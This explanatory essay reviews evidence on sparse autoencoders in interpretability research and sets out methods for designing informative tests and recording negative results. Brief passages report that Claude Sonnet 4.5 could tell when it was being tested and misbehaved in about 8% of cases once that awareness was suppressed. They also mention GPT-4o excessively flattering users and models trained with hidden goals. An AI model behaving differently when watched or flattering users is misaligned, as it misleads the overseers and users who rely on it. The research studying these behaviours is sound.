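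They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, which contains only the information the SAE kept. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it scored about 0.002 lower on new prompts of the familiar kinds but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar ones, so the SAEs had discarded some information that mattered. This favours the explanations based on how the SAEs were trained, though it doesn't show that a better SAE would have won.

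In hindsight, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. That doubt makes the failure much weaker evidence against SAEs. If a project like this would fail 75% of the time even with a good tool, five independent failures would lower the probability of T only from 0.60 to 0.52.

The team wrote that "no individual negative result is a strong update", because nobody yet knows which tasks suit SAEs best. They decided to give SAE research a lower priority based on the whole record, including other teams' failures at probing, steering and unlearning. They argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. They kept SAEs as one tool among others, but speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

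### 113 datasets

A single task may be a bad match for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced that risk by collecting 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They asked whether a practitioner who tries several methods on each task, and keeps the one that does best on held-back data, would get better final results if SAE probes were among the options.

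With plenty of clean data, the practitioner would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would get slightly worse. This is only weak evidence against SAEs, since a linear probe needs little help when data are plentiful. So the researchers tested conditions where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabelled up to half the examples. SAEs did not improve the average in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, such as text in another language, SAE probes often generalised worse than linear probes.

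Because the researchers chose conditions that should favour SAEs, these failures are more informative than losses under ordinary conditions. But they are far from 113 independent failures. The main experiments used one family of SAEs at layer 20 of one model, and the team chose that layer because the competing methods did best there. A probe limited to a few SAE features might do better at another layer, where the model represents the concept more simply. The results held when the team repeated its core experiments on a Llama model with SAEs of a different design. That replication probably adds more to the case against SAEs than several dozen more datasets for Gemma would.

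### SAEs against random ones

Probing can't show whether an SAE has found a model's real features, because nobody knows what those are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained SAEs of four designs, each with dictionary size and number of active entries matching the true number of features and the number used in each activation.

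In the simplest version, all the features were equally common. A design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries for each activation, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none. One found a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 features, although its reconstructions captured about two thirds of the variation in the activations. TopK's success shows that recovery was possible, so the other three failed because of their design.

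The second version was more realistic, because some features were far more common than others. Three designs recovered 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation, because the features they found were mostly the most common ones. The top 8% of features made up roughly 55% of all occurrences, while the rarest appeared about once in 300,000 activations. No method recovered most of the features, so it isn't clear how much better any SAE could have done. The result is still worrying for safety work, where the behaviours of most concern may be rare.

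Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones on real language models. In one kind, the decoder's directions stayed frozen at their random starting values, and in another, the encoder did. In a third, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The table shows their scores on two tests. One is causal editing, which means changing one fact about a subject, such as the country that Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

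| SAE | Reconstruction | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The researchers conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but on these two tests only the third kind does, and it is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature that training moves it towards, whereas two unrelated directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions usually have a similarity close to zero. The truly frozen SAEs did clearly worse, so training matters.

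When the test was to detect a concept with a single SAE feature, an SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as a fully trained one. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. A test that trained and random SAEs pass equally often has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so years of good scores on such tests should have done little to raise confidence in SAEs, and a poor score should do little to lower it. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs in general.

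### The case for keeping SAEs

One defence of SAEs is that they are still improving. When researchers choose features by their effect on a model's output, as Arad and colleagues did, SAE steering scores rise considerably. Smith and colleagues single out Matryoshka SAEs, which greatly reduce feature absorption with only a small change to the training objective. Absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some examples because a more specific one activates instead. Yet Matryoshka SAEs were among the designs that recovered just 7% to 9% of the artificial features, so fixing one fault doesn't necessarily bring an SAE much closer to the true features. Nor can the poor probing results be blamed on a weak design, since the Llama SAEs that Kantamneni's team used were of the TopK type, which did best on the artificial features.

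Another defence is that the tests measured the wrong ability. If SAEs are for discovering concepts that nobody has thought to look for, then doing worse than a probe trained on labelled examples at detecting a known concept is only weak evidence against them.

The DeepMind team's SAE probes did worse than its linear probe, but the SAEs helped the team find a flaw in its data. While preparing the experiment, the team looked at which SAE features best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the best responded to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, and all the harmful prompts were instructions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team doubts that it would have noticed this with linear probes alone. It then corrected this and similar differences between the two sets, which helped the linear probe as much as the SAE probes.

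Even here, the advantage may be convenience. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find faults in datasets, but they got similar results from simple methods without SAEs, such as looking at which texts a linear probe scored highest. People working under time pressure may still prefer SAEs because they show the problem in readable form.

Other researchers are still developing SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool and includes work on SAEs that average over whole turns of a conversation. This shows that capable people still expect SAEs to be useful, but it doesn't test whether they are right.

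### When is a patch a good sign?

Every successful research tradition has had failures and found ways around them. In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge these workarounds. A research programme has a hard core of ideas that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by auxiliary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away past failures. By that standard, defending Newton's mechanics by proposing an unseen planet was progressive when it led to the discovery of Neptune, but not when astronomers proposed Vulcan, which does not exist.

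The hard core of SAE research is the claim that models represent concepts as directions, with more concepts than dimensions, and that a sparse dictionary can recover those directions. Researchers can change the SAE's design, its training data and the choice of features without giving up this core. Some of these changes have been mildly progressive. As expected, training on chat data helped with a chat task, and choosing features by their effect on output improved steering, including for other SAEs and models. But both changes mainly brought SAEs closer to methods that already performed better. A change that let researchers do something they could not do with probes or prompts would be a much better sign.

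In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the core assumption behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs), that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for it, and that much of the confusion in an early image model came from flaws in its architecture and from weak tools. He reports that in a version with later architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He calls his view a working hypothesis. If he is right, SAEs do badly because they try to separate concepts that were never mixed, and their failure would be good news for interpretability as a whole.

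Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating research programme. He thought staying with one could be rational, since some recover, as long as its members are honest about its record. Paul Feyerabend replied that a standard with no time limit forbids nothing. This objection is a serious problem for a theory of rationality but a smaller one for a research group, which only has to decide what to do for the next few months.

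Suppose another SAE project would take one month and save three months of later work if T is true, but nothing if T is false. The project is worth starting if the probability of T is above one third. After five failures, the decision can depend on how much those failures have in common. The probability is 0.37 if they overlap enough to count as two, so the group should go ahead, but 0.13 if they are independent, so it should stop.

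Repairing a tool makes most sense when a check has traced its failure to a particular fault, as with the missing chat data. Researchers should say beforehand how much the repair ought to help. If another tool already does a job better, as linear probes do for detecting a concept that researchers can label, switching to it for that job is simpler. Abandoning a tool altogether is justified only if it has failed across different designs and models, on tasks where a good version should have succeeded. SAEs have failed across designs and models, but researchers still disagree about which tasks a good SAE should succeed at. DeepMind's team mostly stopped trying to repair SAEs and kept them for exploration, which fits this evidence fairly well.

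### Judging tools by tasks

Nine months later, the same team went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It did so partly because progress had been disappointing, both its own and others', and partly because most existing techniques were hard to apply to large models that act over many steps. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for a more distant goal. One such task is to find the hidden goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail.

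SAEs were the team's main cautionary example. The team spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. It later felt that this work had taught it little about what SAEs were good for, and that it had learned far more from the probing task. Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines later supported this judgement by showing how little a reconstruction score guarantees.

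Nanda opened a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with a success. Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, but the model could often tell it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. SAE features did no better than the plain steering vector. This is a persuasive use of model internals, although the vector might also have encouraged misbehaviour directly. Nanda's team raises this possibility but doubts it.

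A common objection to proxy tasks is that people learn to pass them without getting closer to the real goal. A lie detector might score perfectly in the laboratory by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss every careful liar. Nanda's team gives this sort of example and advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which a proxy could mislead them. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't include a way to notice the problem in time. Reconstruction error was also a proxy, and the field pursued it for a long while before finding out how little it proved. Researchers are only somewhat less likely to fool themselves with a task that matters for its own sake.

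### How much patience?

Another objection is that understanding takes time. Newton could hardly have named a practical task that his mechanics would improve before he had worked it out. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues that the field should keep trying to fully understand how networks work. He points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model, and says that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on.

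Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should pursue basic science, but thinks that too many already do, because they enjoy it. It recommends limiting open-ended exploration, often to about two weeks, and then checking whether the results can improve anything measurable. Researchers can decide to continue after that check, and the team allows longer periods where experiments take longer, though two weeks would have been far too short for most of the great theories. A correct prediction about a model also counts as a measurable result, and a deep theory should be able to supply one fairly early. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* likewise concludes that each side of the dispute is right about something important but also misses something.

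Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field more broadly. He argues that networks are not too complex to understand, since they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists are not discouraged by much harder cases. As evidence of practical benefit, he lists improvements that came from studying how networks work, including better designs for image models and for alternatives to the transformer. He adds that number theory seemed useless before modern encryption, and that many researchers once mocked neural networks.

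These replies are a better defense of interpretability in general than of any one tool. Potts counts almost any careful analysis of a network as interpretability, so the successes he cites provide little evidence about SAEs. His historical examples are also all obscure fields that later became essential. For each of these, several others may have stayed obscure, and we can't judge from the successes alone how long to wait.

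Potts is more cautious about safety, where he says he has no success story. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of the model's internals to predict the problem or find the fix. If his own reputation depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. He wrote this in August 2025, before Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, which is closer to the kind of success he wanted.

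Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. It used to aim mainly at a complete understanding of models by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and has begun to study model cognition at other levels of abstraction. The first reasons Lindsey gives are that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down and that investigators now have to explain real incidents of misbehaviour. A team could change its priorities to meet these new needs even if its earlier tools had worked well, so the change should not count as another failure of SAEs.

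One of the team's newer tools will face the same questions as SAEs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which was a poor guide with SAEs, and nothing in it directly requires the descriptions to be true. But the researchers also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and these agents did better than agents with other tools. That is much better evidence than SAEs had at a similar age, although it comes from only one benchmark.

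## How can a test be designed so that its failure is informative?

The DeepMind team's SAEs lost to linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and the team began to doubt only afterward that even an ideal SAE should win. If it had raised that doubt before the experiment, it could have picked a task on which a good SAE should beat a probe. Researchers need to decide beforehand whether a method should win a test, because once they know the result, they can usually find a reason to dismiss it.

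### From a claim to a prediction

The team in the flattery example first has to choose which claim to test. Suppose the claim is that the chatbot uses this feature when it praises bad poems. Ablation is then a better test than steering. The prediction needs a direction (praise falls), a minimum size (by at least 10 percentage points) and a list of things that should not change, such as praise for good poems and the ability to add numbers.

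Hu and colleagues recommend deriving such predictions from the operation a component is supposed to perform, including which later quantities should change and which should stay about the same. Lee and colleagues look for predictions that differ between rival interpretations. The feature might represent warmth in general. If it does, clamping it should also make thank-you letters colder, so the team should test those too.

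*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) reports an experiment planned this way. Language models doing long calculations sometimes write the wrong plus or minus sign and then do the rest of the arithmetic correctly. The researchers used 1,000 solutions from five models to find late layers that push towards a minus, and a direction for that push. They then recorded their predictions and pass marks in a version-control system before scoring 2,253 new solutions. Of 29 scored predictions, 23 passed. The researchers attribute some of the misses to quirks of where they chose to measure. Because the original predictions are on record, readers can tell that these explanations were added after the results.

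They also tested signs that the edit should not have affected. The table shows the results on calculus problems when they subtracted the minus direction at the greatest planned strength.

| Sign the model had written | Llama-3.3-70B | Mistral-Small | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong minus, flipped | 21 of 26 | 69 of 91 | 4 of 108 |
| Correct minus, flipped | 24 of 24 | 86 of 114 | 0 of 130 |
| Correct plus, flipped | 0 of 46 | 79 of 85 | 0 of 66 |

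The rows below the top one show that in Llama the edit removes minus signs whether they are right or wrong. In Mistral it also changes correct plus signs, which should not happen if the edit only removes a tendency to write minus. From the top row alone, the edit would seem to repair errors in both models.

### Controls and a baseline

A positive control shows whether the test can detect an effect at all. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes both a good one and a bad one. The researchers trained SAEs on two small Pythia models and selected features with a strong statistical link to a particular next word. They ablated each feature and checked whether the model got worse at predicting that word in particular. It did for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about equally active.

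The other 55% might have had effects that the test missed. To check, the researchers ablated directions they had constructed to influence the word's score. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions and 40% of the real features. If real effects were as easy to detect as constructed ones, the true share of features with effects would be about 0.40 / 0.90, or 44%, so missed effects would explain little of the shortfall. Real effects are probably harder to detect, though. Across both models, 65% of features passed when the researchers instead activated them where they were normally inactive.

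In the larger model, ablating the constructed directions often had the wrong effect, so the positive control failed. But the same test supported 42% and 58% of the real features at the two layers studied, and almost none of the matched controls. The test could evidently detect something, which suggests that the constructed directions were at fault. A safer positive control is a direction whose effect other researchers have already demonstrated in the same model. The flattery team, for example, could clamp a known refusal feature with the same code. Asking the chatbot for harsh criticism would also be useful, but it would check only the scoring.

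A random control should match the real intervention in location as well as size, as it does in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026). *Prune to Probe* (2026) also sets a limit on the random control's own effect. If random changes at a location move the result substantially, the method rejects that location, even when the chosen change has a much larger effect. This will discard some genuine mechanisms in sensitive locations, but it prevents a location from being mistaken for a special one because it is sensitive to any change.

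In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) chose five attention heads in GPT-2 small using one half of the data, then used the other half to compare them with 1,000 random sets of five. On a word-copying task, ablating a chosen head lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for a random head. None of the random sets had as large an effect as the chosen set.

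It was less clear whether these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.078). Huang committed to a single larger rerun, which gave p = 0.274. Without that commitment, it would have been tempting to keep rerunning the experiment until the result looked significant.

The baseline should get as much tuning as the intervention. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could predict how a model's behaviour would change when researchers edited its prompt. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Without the second group, readers could easily have credited the tools for every correct prediction.

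### Strength and measurement

Agarwal and colleagues predicted that their edit would fail in Phi-4, and it flipped only 5 of 122 wrong minus signs on held-out matrix problems. Broken code would also have produced a failure, but the code was working. The edit reduced the wrong sign's lead over the right one by an average of 9.0 logits (a model's raw scores for possible next tokens), twice the 4.5 in Llama, where 42 of 121 signs flipped. It flipped fewer signs in Phi because the wrong sign started with a much larger lead there, typically 17.8 logits.

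Counting flips makes Phi look almost immune to an edit that moved its scores more than it moved Llama's. In a separate test on 57 solutions, the researchers raised the strength at a single layer to four times the usual maximum and flipped 12 signs. These results are good evidence that Phi is hard to steer at ordinary strengths, but they don't show that the direction has no causal role in Phi. A test plan should cover a range of strengths and record a continuous measure as well as the final answer.

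Huang gives two simpler cases. GPT-2 small got 0% on the arithmetic task, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. It got 99.5% on copying, where an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing an answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) found no effect specific to its chosen direction in generated text, but attributed this to limited resolution because the intervention rarely changed the top-ranked token. The researchers also made one deliberately large edit to confirm that the intervention could change the text.

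The plan also needs a manipulation check. Huang started from existing code that was supposed to set one head to zero but applied the zeroing after the layer had mixed the heads together. None of the five heads that seemed most important under this code were among the top five under the corrected version.

### What a null result excludes

Suppose an intervention has a true success rate of *p* and the trials are independent. The chance of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

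(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A team needs 59 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 5% with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. To rule out a rate of 1%, it needs 299.

A failed intervention is more informative when it has been tested on more cases. In the study of agents that ask needless questions, setting the ambiguity direction to "clear" stopped none of 76 needless questions in Gemma, which excludes a success rate above about 4%. In the reverse test, one model asked a question in 0 of 13 cases. That excludes only rates above 21%, so the intervention could still have an effect that many people would find useful.

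Medical researchers use the same approximation, known as the rule of three, when they observe no cases of a side effect in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that they must also ask how thoroughly the trial looked for it. Similarly, clamping corrected 0 of 79 misses in the medical study, which excludes a correction rate above 4% only if the clamp was actually applied to the model. The rule also applies to claims of safety. In Llama, 0 of 46 plus signs flipped, which is still consistent with a damage rate of up to 6%.

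The rule of three doesn't work when some outcomes would change anyway, so the team then has to compare two rates. Suppose the chatbot praises 80 of 100 bad poems normally and 76 of another 100 with the feature clamped. The drop is 4 points, with a 95% interval from an increase of 7.5 points to a drop of 15.5. The team has found no effect, but it has not excluded the 10-point drop it had called useful.

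With 1,000 poems in each group and the same percentages, the interval runs from a drop of 0.4 points to one of 7.6. The team has now found an effect, because the interval excludes zero, and ruled out a useful one, because the whole interval falls short of the minimum the team set beforehand. A p-value above 0.05 would show only that the interval includes zero, which does not by itself rule out a useful effect.

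Small samples also weaken a failure as evidence, because they make a test more likely to miss a real effect. The earlier illustrative calculation assumed a 10% chance of missing one, and a failure lowered confidence in the hypothesis from 0.70 to 0.27 when the team was 95% sure of its intervention. If the chance of missing a real effect is 50%, confidence falls only to 0.57.

The team must also decide in advance when to stop collecting data. If there is no effect, someone who tests for significance at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first positive result, will still report one about 19% of the time. Fixing the sample size and testing only once, at the end, keeps that rate at 5%.

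### Treating interventions as a sample

Interpretability researchers often watch results arrive and stop once the answer looks clear. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides error bounds that remain valid when they do this. The method treats each intervention as a draw from a population. The researcher declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, then estimates the average score over that population.

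For activation patching, the score is the share of the normal behaviour that the patch restores, calculated the same way as the tracing effect in the editing experiments. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. If the researcher fixes *n* in advance, the estimate lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*) of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ.

Looking repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to mislead. The simplest remedy divides the permitted error δ among all possible looks, so that the look after *n* draws gets

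δₙ = 6δ / (π²*n*²)

The error probabilities allotted to the intervals add up to δ, so the chance that any interval misses the true average is at most δ, no matter when the researcher stops. At 95% confidence and 2,000 draws, the margin of error is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single look planned in advance.

A second version usually gives much narrower intervals. For each possible average *m*, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below *m*. Each draw multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(score − *m*), where λ is a bet chosen from earlier results. If *m* is the true average, the bets are fair, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. The method can therefore exclude any *m* for which the money grows that much.

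Asiaee compared the betting method with a simpler one on circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, using the task of completing sentences such as "John gave a drink to" with the right name. Patching the heads restored 96% to 97% of the normal behaviour. For the seven-head circuit, the betting method established that recovery was above 90% after 118 draws, while the simpler method had not established this after 2,000. A result of "not certified" may therefore mean only that the test ran out of draws.

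To establish a failure, a team can keep sampling until the upper bound on the effect falls below the smallest useful effect. If the budget runs out first, the result is inconclusive. Researchers can also sample more heavily where they expect problems and correct for this with weights. In one comparison, though, this took a median of 118 draws to expose a poor explanation, compared with 88 for ordinary sampling.

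The result depends on which interventions the researcher samples. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version, while swapping some internal values between images. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version that kept half the units in one layer agreed with the original 99% of the time. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%. Likewise, a team that samples mostly weak clamps could certify a tiny average effect even if the strongest clamps stop the flattery completely. As Asiaee acknowledges, the bounds also can't show whether the score measures the right thing.

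### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, combines many of these precautions in a three-stage procedure:

1. Predict: derive a prediction that could fail from the proposed mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it blind on new models.
2. Intervene: change the weights or clamp activations, with controls and several strengths, and report the size of the effect.
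3. Validate: check whether the claim holds under unfamiliar conditions, with all settings frozen.

Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. The proposed mechanism involved internal dimensions that do not respond to the input. A blind prediction scored 0.97 (chance is 0.5) on 300 new models. The intervention had the expected effect in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. By the rule of three, those 160 successes exclude a failure rate above about 2% in similar cases.

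More tellingly, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet the thresholds registered for them, which makes the successes more believable.

The procedure is hard to apply to large language models because nobody can train 300 new ones for a test. Researchers can use new prompts and tasks instead, but the results support a claim only about the model tested. A claim that held in all five of five independently chosen models could still fail in up to 45% of others.

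Some claims describe a whole computation instead of one feature. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) provides a test that can show which step of the description is wrong. The researcher translates the model's activations into the description's terms, carries out one step by the description's rules, and translates the result back into activations. The researcher then lets the model finish and checks whether its answer has changed.

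Palumbo and colleagues also replace all the steps up to a given point, because small errors can accumulate. If replacing any one of ten steps changes 2% of the answers, replacing all ten could change far more. The share of changed answers is a proportion, so it has a standard confidence interval. But the test requires a description precise enough to run as a program, and Palumbo and colleagues applied it only to small transformers trained on modular addition and a logic problem.

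### Deciding what each outcome would mean

Before running the experiment, the team should make a table of what it will conclude from each combination of results. An effect is "present" if it reaches the minimum size and clearly exceeds the random control, and "absent" if the data exclude an effect of that size. If the interval is too wide to support either label, the team needs more data.

| Positive control | Internal change | Target effect | What the result supports |
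|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Confirmed | Present | The claim under test |
| Passes | Confirmed | Absent | The claim is probably false, unless later layers compensated |
| Passes | Not confirmed | Present | Something other than the intended change caused the effect |
| Passes | Not confirmed | Absent | The intervention probably missed, so the claim remains untested |
| Fails | Confirmed | Present | The effect may be real and the positive control badly chosen |
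| Fails | Confirmed | Absent | The test may be unable to detect the effect |
| Fails | Not confirmed | Present | Noise or a scoring error is likely |
| Fails | Not confirmed | Absent | The procedure is probably broken |

### What a strong design costs

Good designs take time and data. Agarwal and colleagues had to give one model 4,050 matrix problems to collect enough sign errors, and still had only 14 held-out wrong minus signs for Llama in calculus. They scored a single token because full solutions ran to thousands of characters and often ended without a usable answer at high strengths. With the controls and the narrow measure, their result was easier to interpret, but they learned less about how the edit affects a finished solution.

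Exploratory work can't follow such a plan from the start. Nobody could have named the layers that write minus signs before looking for them, and a team that only tested predictions would seldom find anything unexpected to make predictions about. Orgad and colleagues, who want interpretability to produce practical results, also say they don't mean to downplay exploratory research. A sensible compromise is to explore freely on one part of the data and keep the rest for testing any claim that others will rely on.

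Some precautions require little computation. Huang's full experiment on GPT-2 small, including the 1,000 random sets, took under four minutes on a computer without a graphics card. The random sets needed no extra runs because Huang had already measured every head separately and could average those results. These averages don't show what happens when five heads are missing at once, which would require new runs for every set.

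## How can research groups record failures so that others learn from them?

Even a well-designed test helps only the team that ran it if nobody else hears the result. People outside the team then overrate the tool, and some of them repeat the experiment.

### Why failures go missing

In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) attribute the shortage of published failures to how the field judges papers. Reviewers find novelty and significance hard to assess, so they tend to rely on whether a new method beats the best existing one. Researchers often drop a method that doesn't and work on something easier to publish. Karl and colleagues think failures of established methods are easier to publish than failures of new ones. For example, researchers can publish that SAEs lose to linear probes, but usually not that their new way of clamping did nothing.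 *Reproducibility* (2025) adds that negative results take time to write up and attract few citations.

Other failures are too small for a paper. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example recorded only in a comment under a blog post. A researcher re-tested a well-known account of how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences such as "John gave a drink to", and found that under a different test the proposed mechanism recovered only a fraction of the original effect. Anyone building on that account would want to know this, but few would find the comment. Lan and colleagues say that much similar knowledge is in chat servers and social media threads, which may disappear.

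Research groups also have no agreed format for reporting failures. One team counts corrected errors, another reports a drop in log-probability, and many don't say whether they checked that the intervention took place. Readers may therefore be unable to compare the failures they find.

### How large is the bias?

The most detailed count of favourable and unfavourable results comes from a neighbouring field. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles that compared machine learning with standard numerical methods for solving equations related to fluid flow. Machine learning did better in 76 of them and worse in four. They judged that 60 of the 76 used a weak baseline. When they repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method did better in seven.

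McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 60 articles on a type of neural network known to be slower than standard methods. Only 7 of them reported how the speeds compared, while 80% of the 76 winning articles mentioned their advantage in the abstract. Part of this difference arises because McGreivy and Hakim had selected the winning articles for making such a comparison. Some of the 60 teams may also have cared about something other than speed.

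No comparable count seems to exist for interpretability, so the evidence there is thin. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) suggests what a full record might look like. It reports results for all 141 hypotheses its researchers tested about the internals of AI models trained on biological data. About 70 clearly failed and 30 were inconclusive. Another 40 had some support, but fewer than 15 of those survived the strictest control. A paper that reported only those few would have made the project look consistently successful. The project searched unusually widely, though, so its failure rate may not be typical.

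### Informal updates

Some teams publish informal notes rather than papers. Anthropic started its *Circuits Updates* to share early ideas and minor points that its interpretability team was unlikely to turn into papers. Anthropic asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted the format in 2024 and explicitly included replications and negative results.

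DeepMind's first update reports several failures of a kind that usually goes unpublished. The team tried "ghost grads", Anthropic's method for reviving SAE dictionary entries that never activate, and found that it did worse than the existing remedy, though a small change made it competitive. The team also tried to train SAEs on artificial transformers whose inner workings are already known, and ran into so many difficulties that it now doubts the approach. Each result is too small for its own paper but could save another group some weeks of work.

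An update can also explain why an intervention failed. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features that both responded to the word "green" and promoted words related to green. Inhibiting one changed a model's answer to "What is the color of grass?" from green to red, while inhibiting the other did nothing. The ineffective feature fed into later features for the numerical codes that represent colours in software. When the question was about the code for green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer to the code for blue, so its label had been roughly right, but the researchers had first tested it with the wrong question.

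Anthropic then tested whether information about these later connections helps a language model guess which of several similar features will steer. Over ten groups of features, the correct feature's average rank improved from 0.446 to 0.355, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ten groups are too few to support a firm conclusion, which is a good reason to publish the result as a note.

Each team chooses what to include in these updates, so readers can't tell how many attempts were left out. They also can't search for every failed clamp on a given model. Researchers apparently find the format worth the effort, since DeepMind copied it and Anthropic was still using it in June 2026. DeepMind also used such an update to report that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. But nobody seems to have measured whether these updates prevent duplicated work.

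### Workshops for negative results

Researchers who want formal credit for a failure can submit it to a specialized workshop. Karl and colleagues describe two. The 2023 edition of *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, focused on how large pretrained models fail. The *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* invites unexpected results in natural language processing (NLP) that have lessons for future research.

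Both favour surprising failures that the researchers can explain. If a clamp had no effect and the team never worked out why, the result would be hard to get accepted, although outsiders need such results to estimate how often a method fails. Karl and colleagues give no figures on whether the workshops have changed what people publish. They report that an online journal with a similar aim had seen little activity in recent years, so offering a place to publish is evidently not enough.

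### Registering a test in advance

A team can preregister a study by posting a dated plan of its hypotheses and analysis before running it. In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argued for both. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people who discuss preregistration often don't make clear whether they mean a plan that reviewers have approved. The difference matters for failures that might otherwise go unreported, because a public plan at least shows that a study existed, but only guaranteed publication removes much of the reason to abandon a disappointing one.

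Registered reports have the best evidence of an effect, though it comes from psychology. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Sungmin Lee, 2026) cites a study in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers may choose this format for riskier hypotheses, so publication bias may not explain the whole difference.

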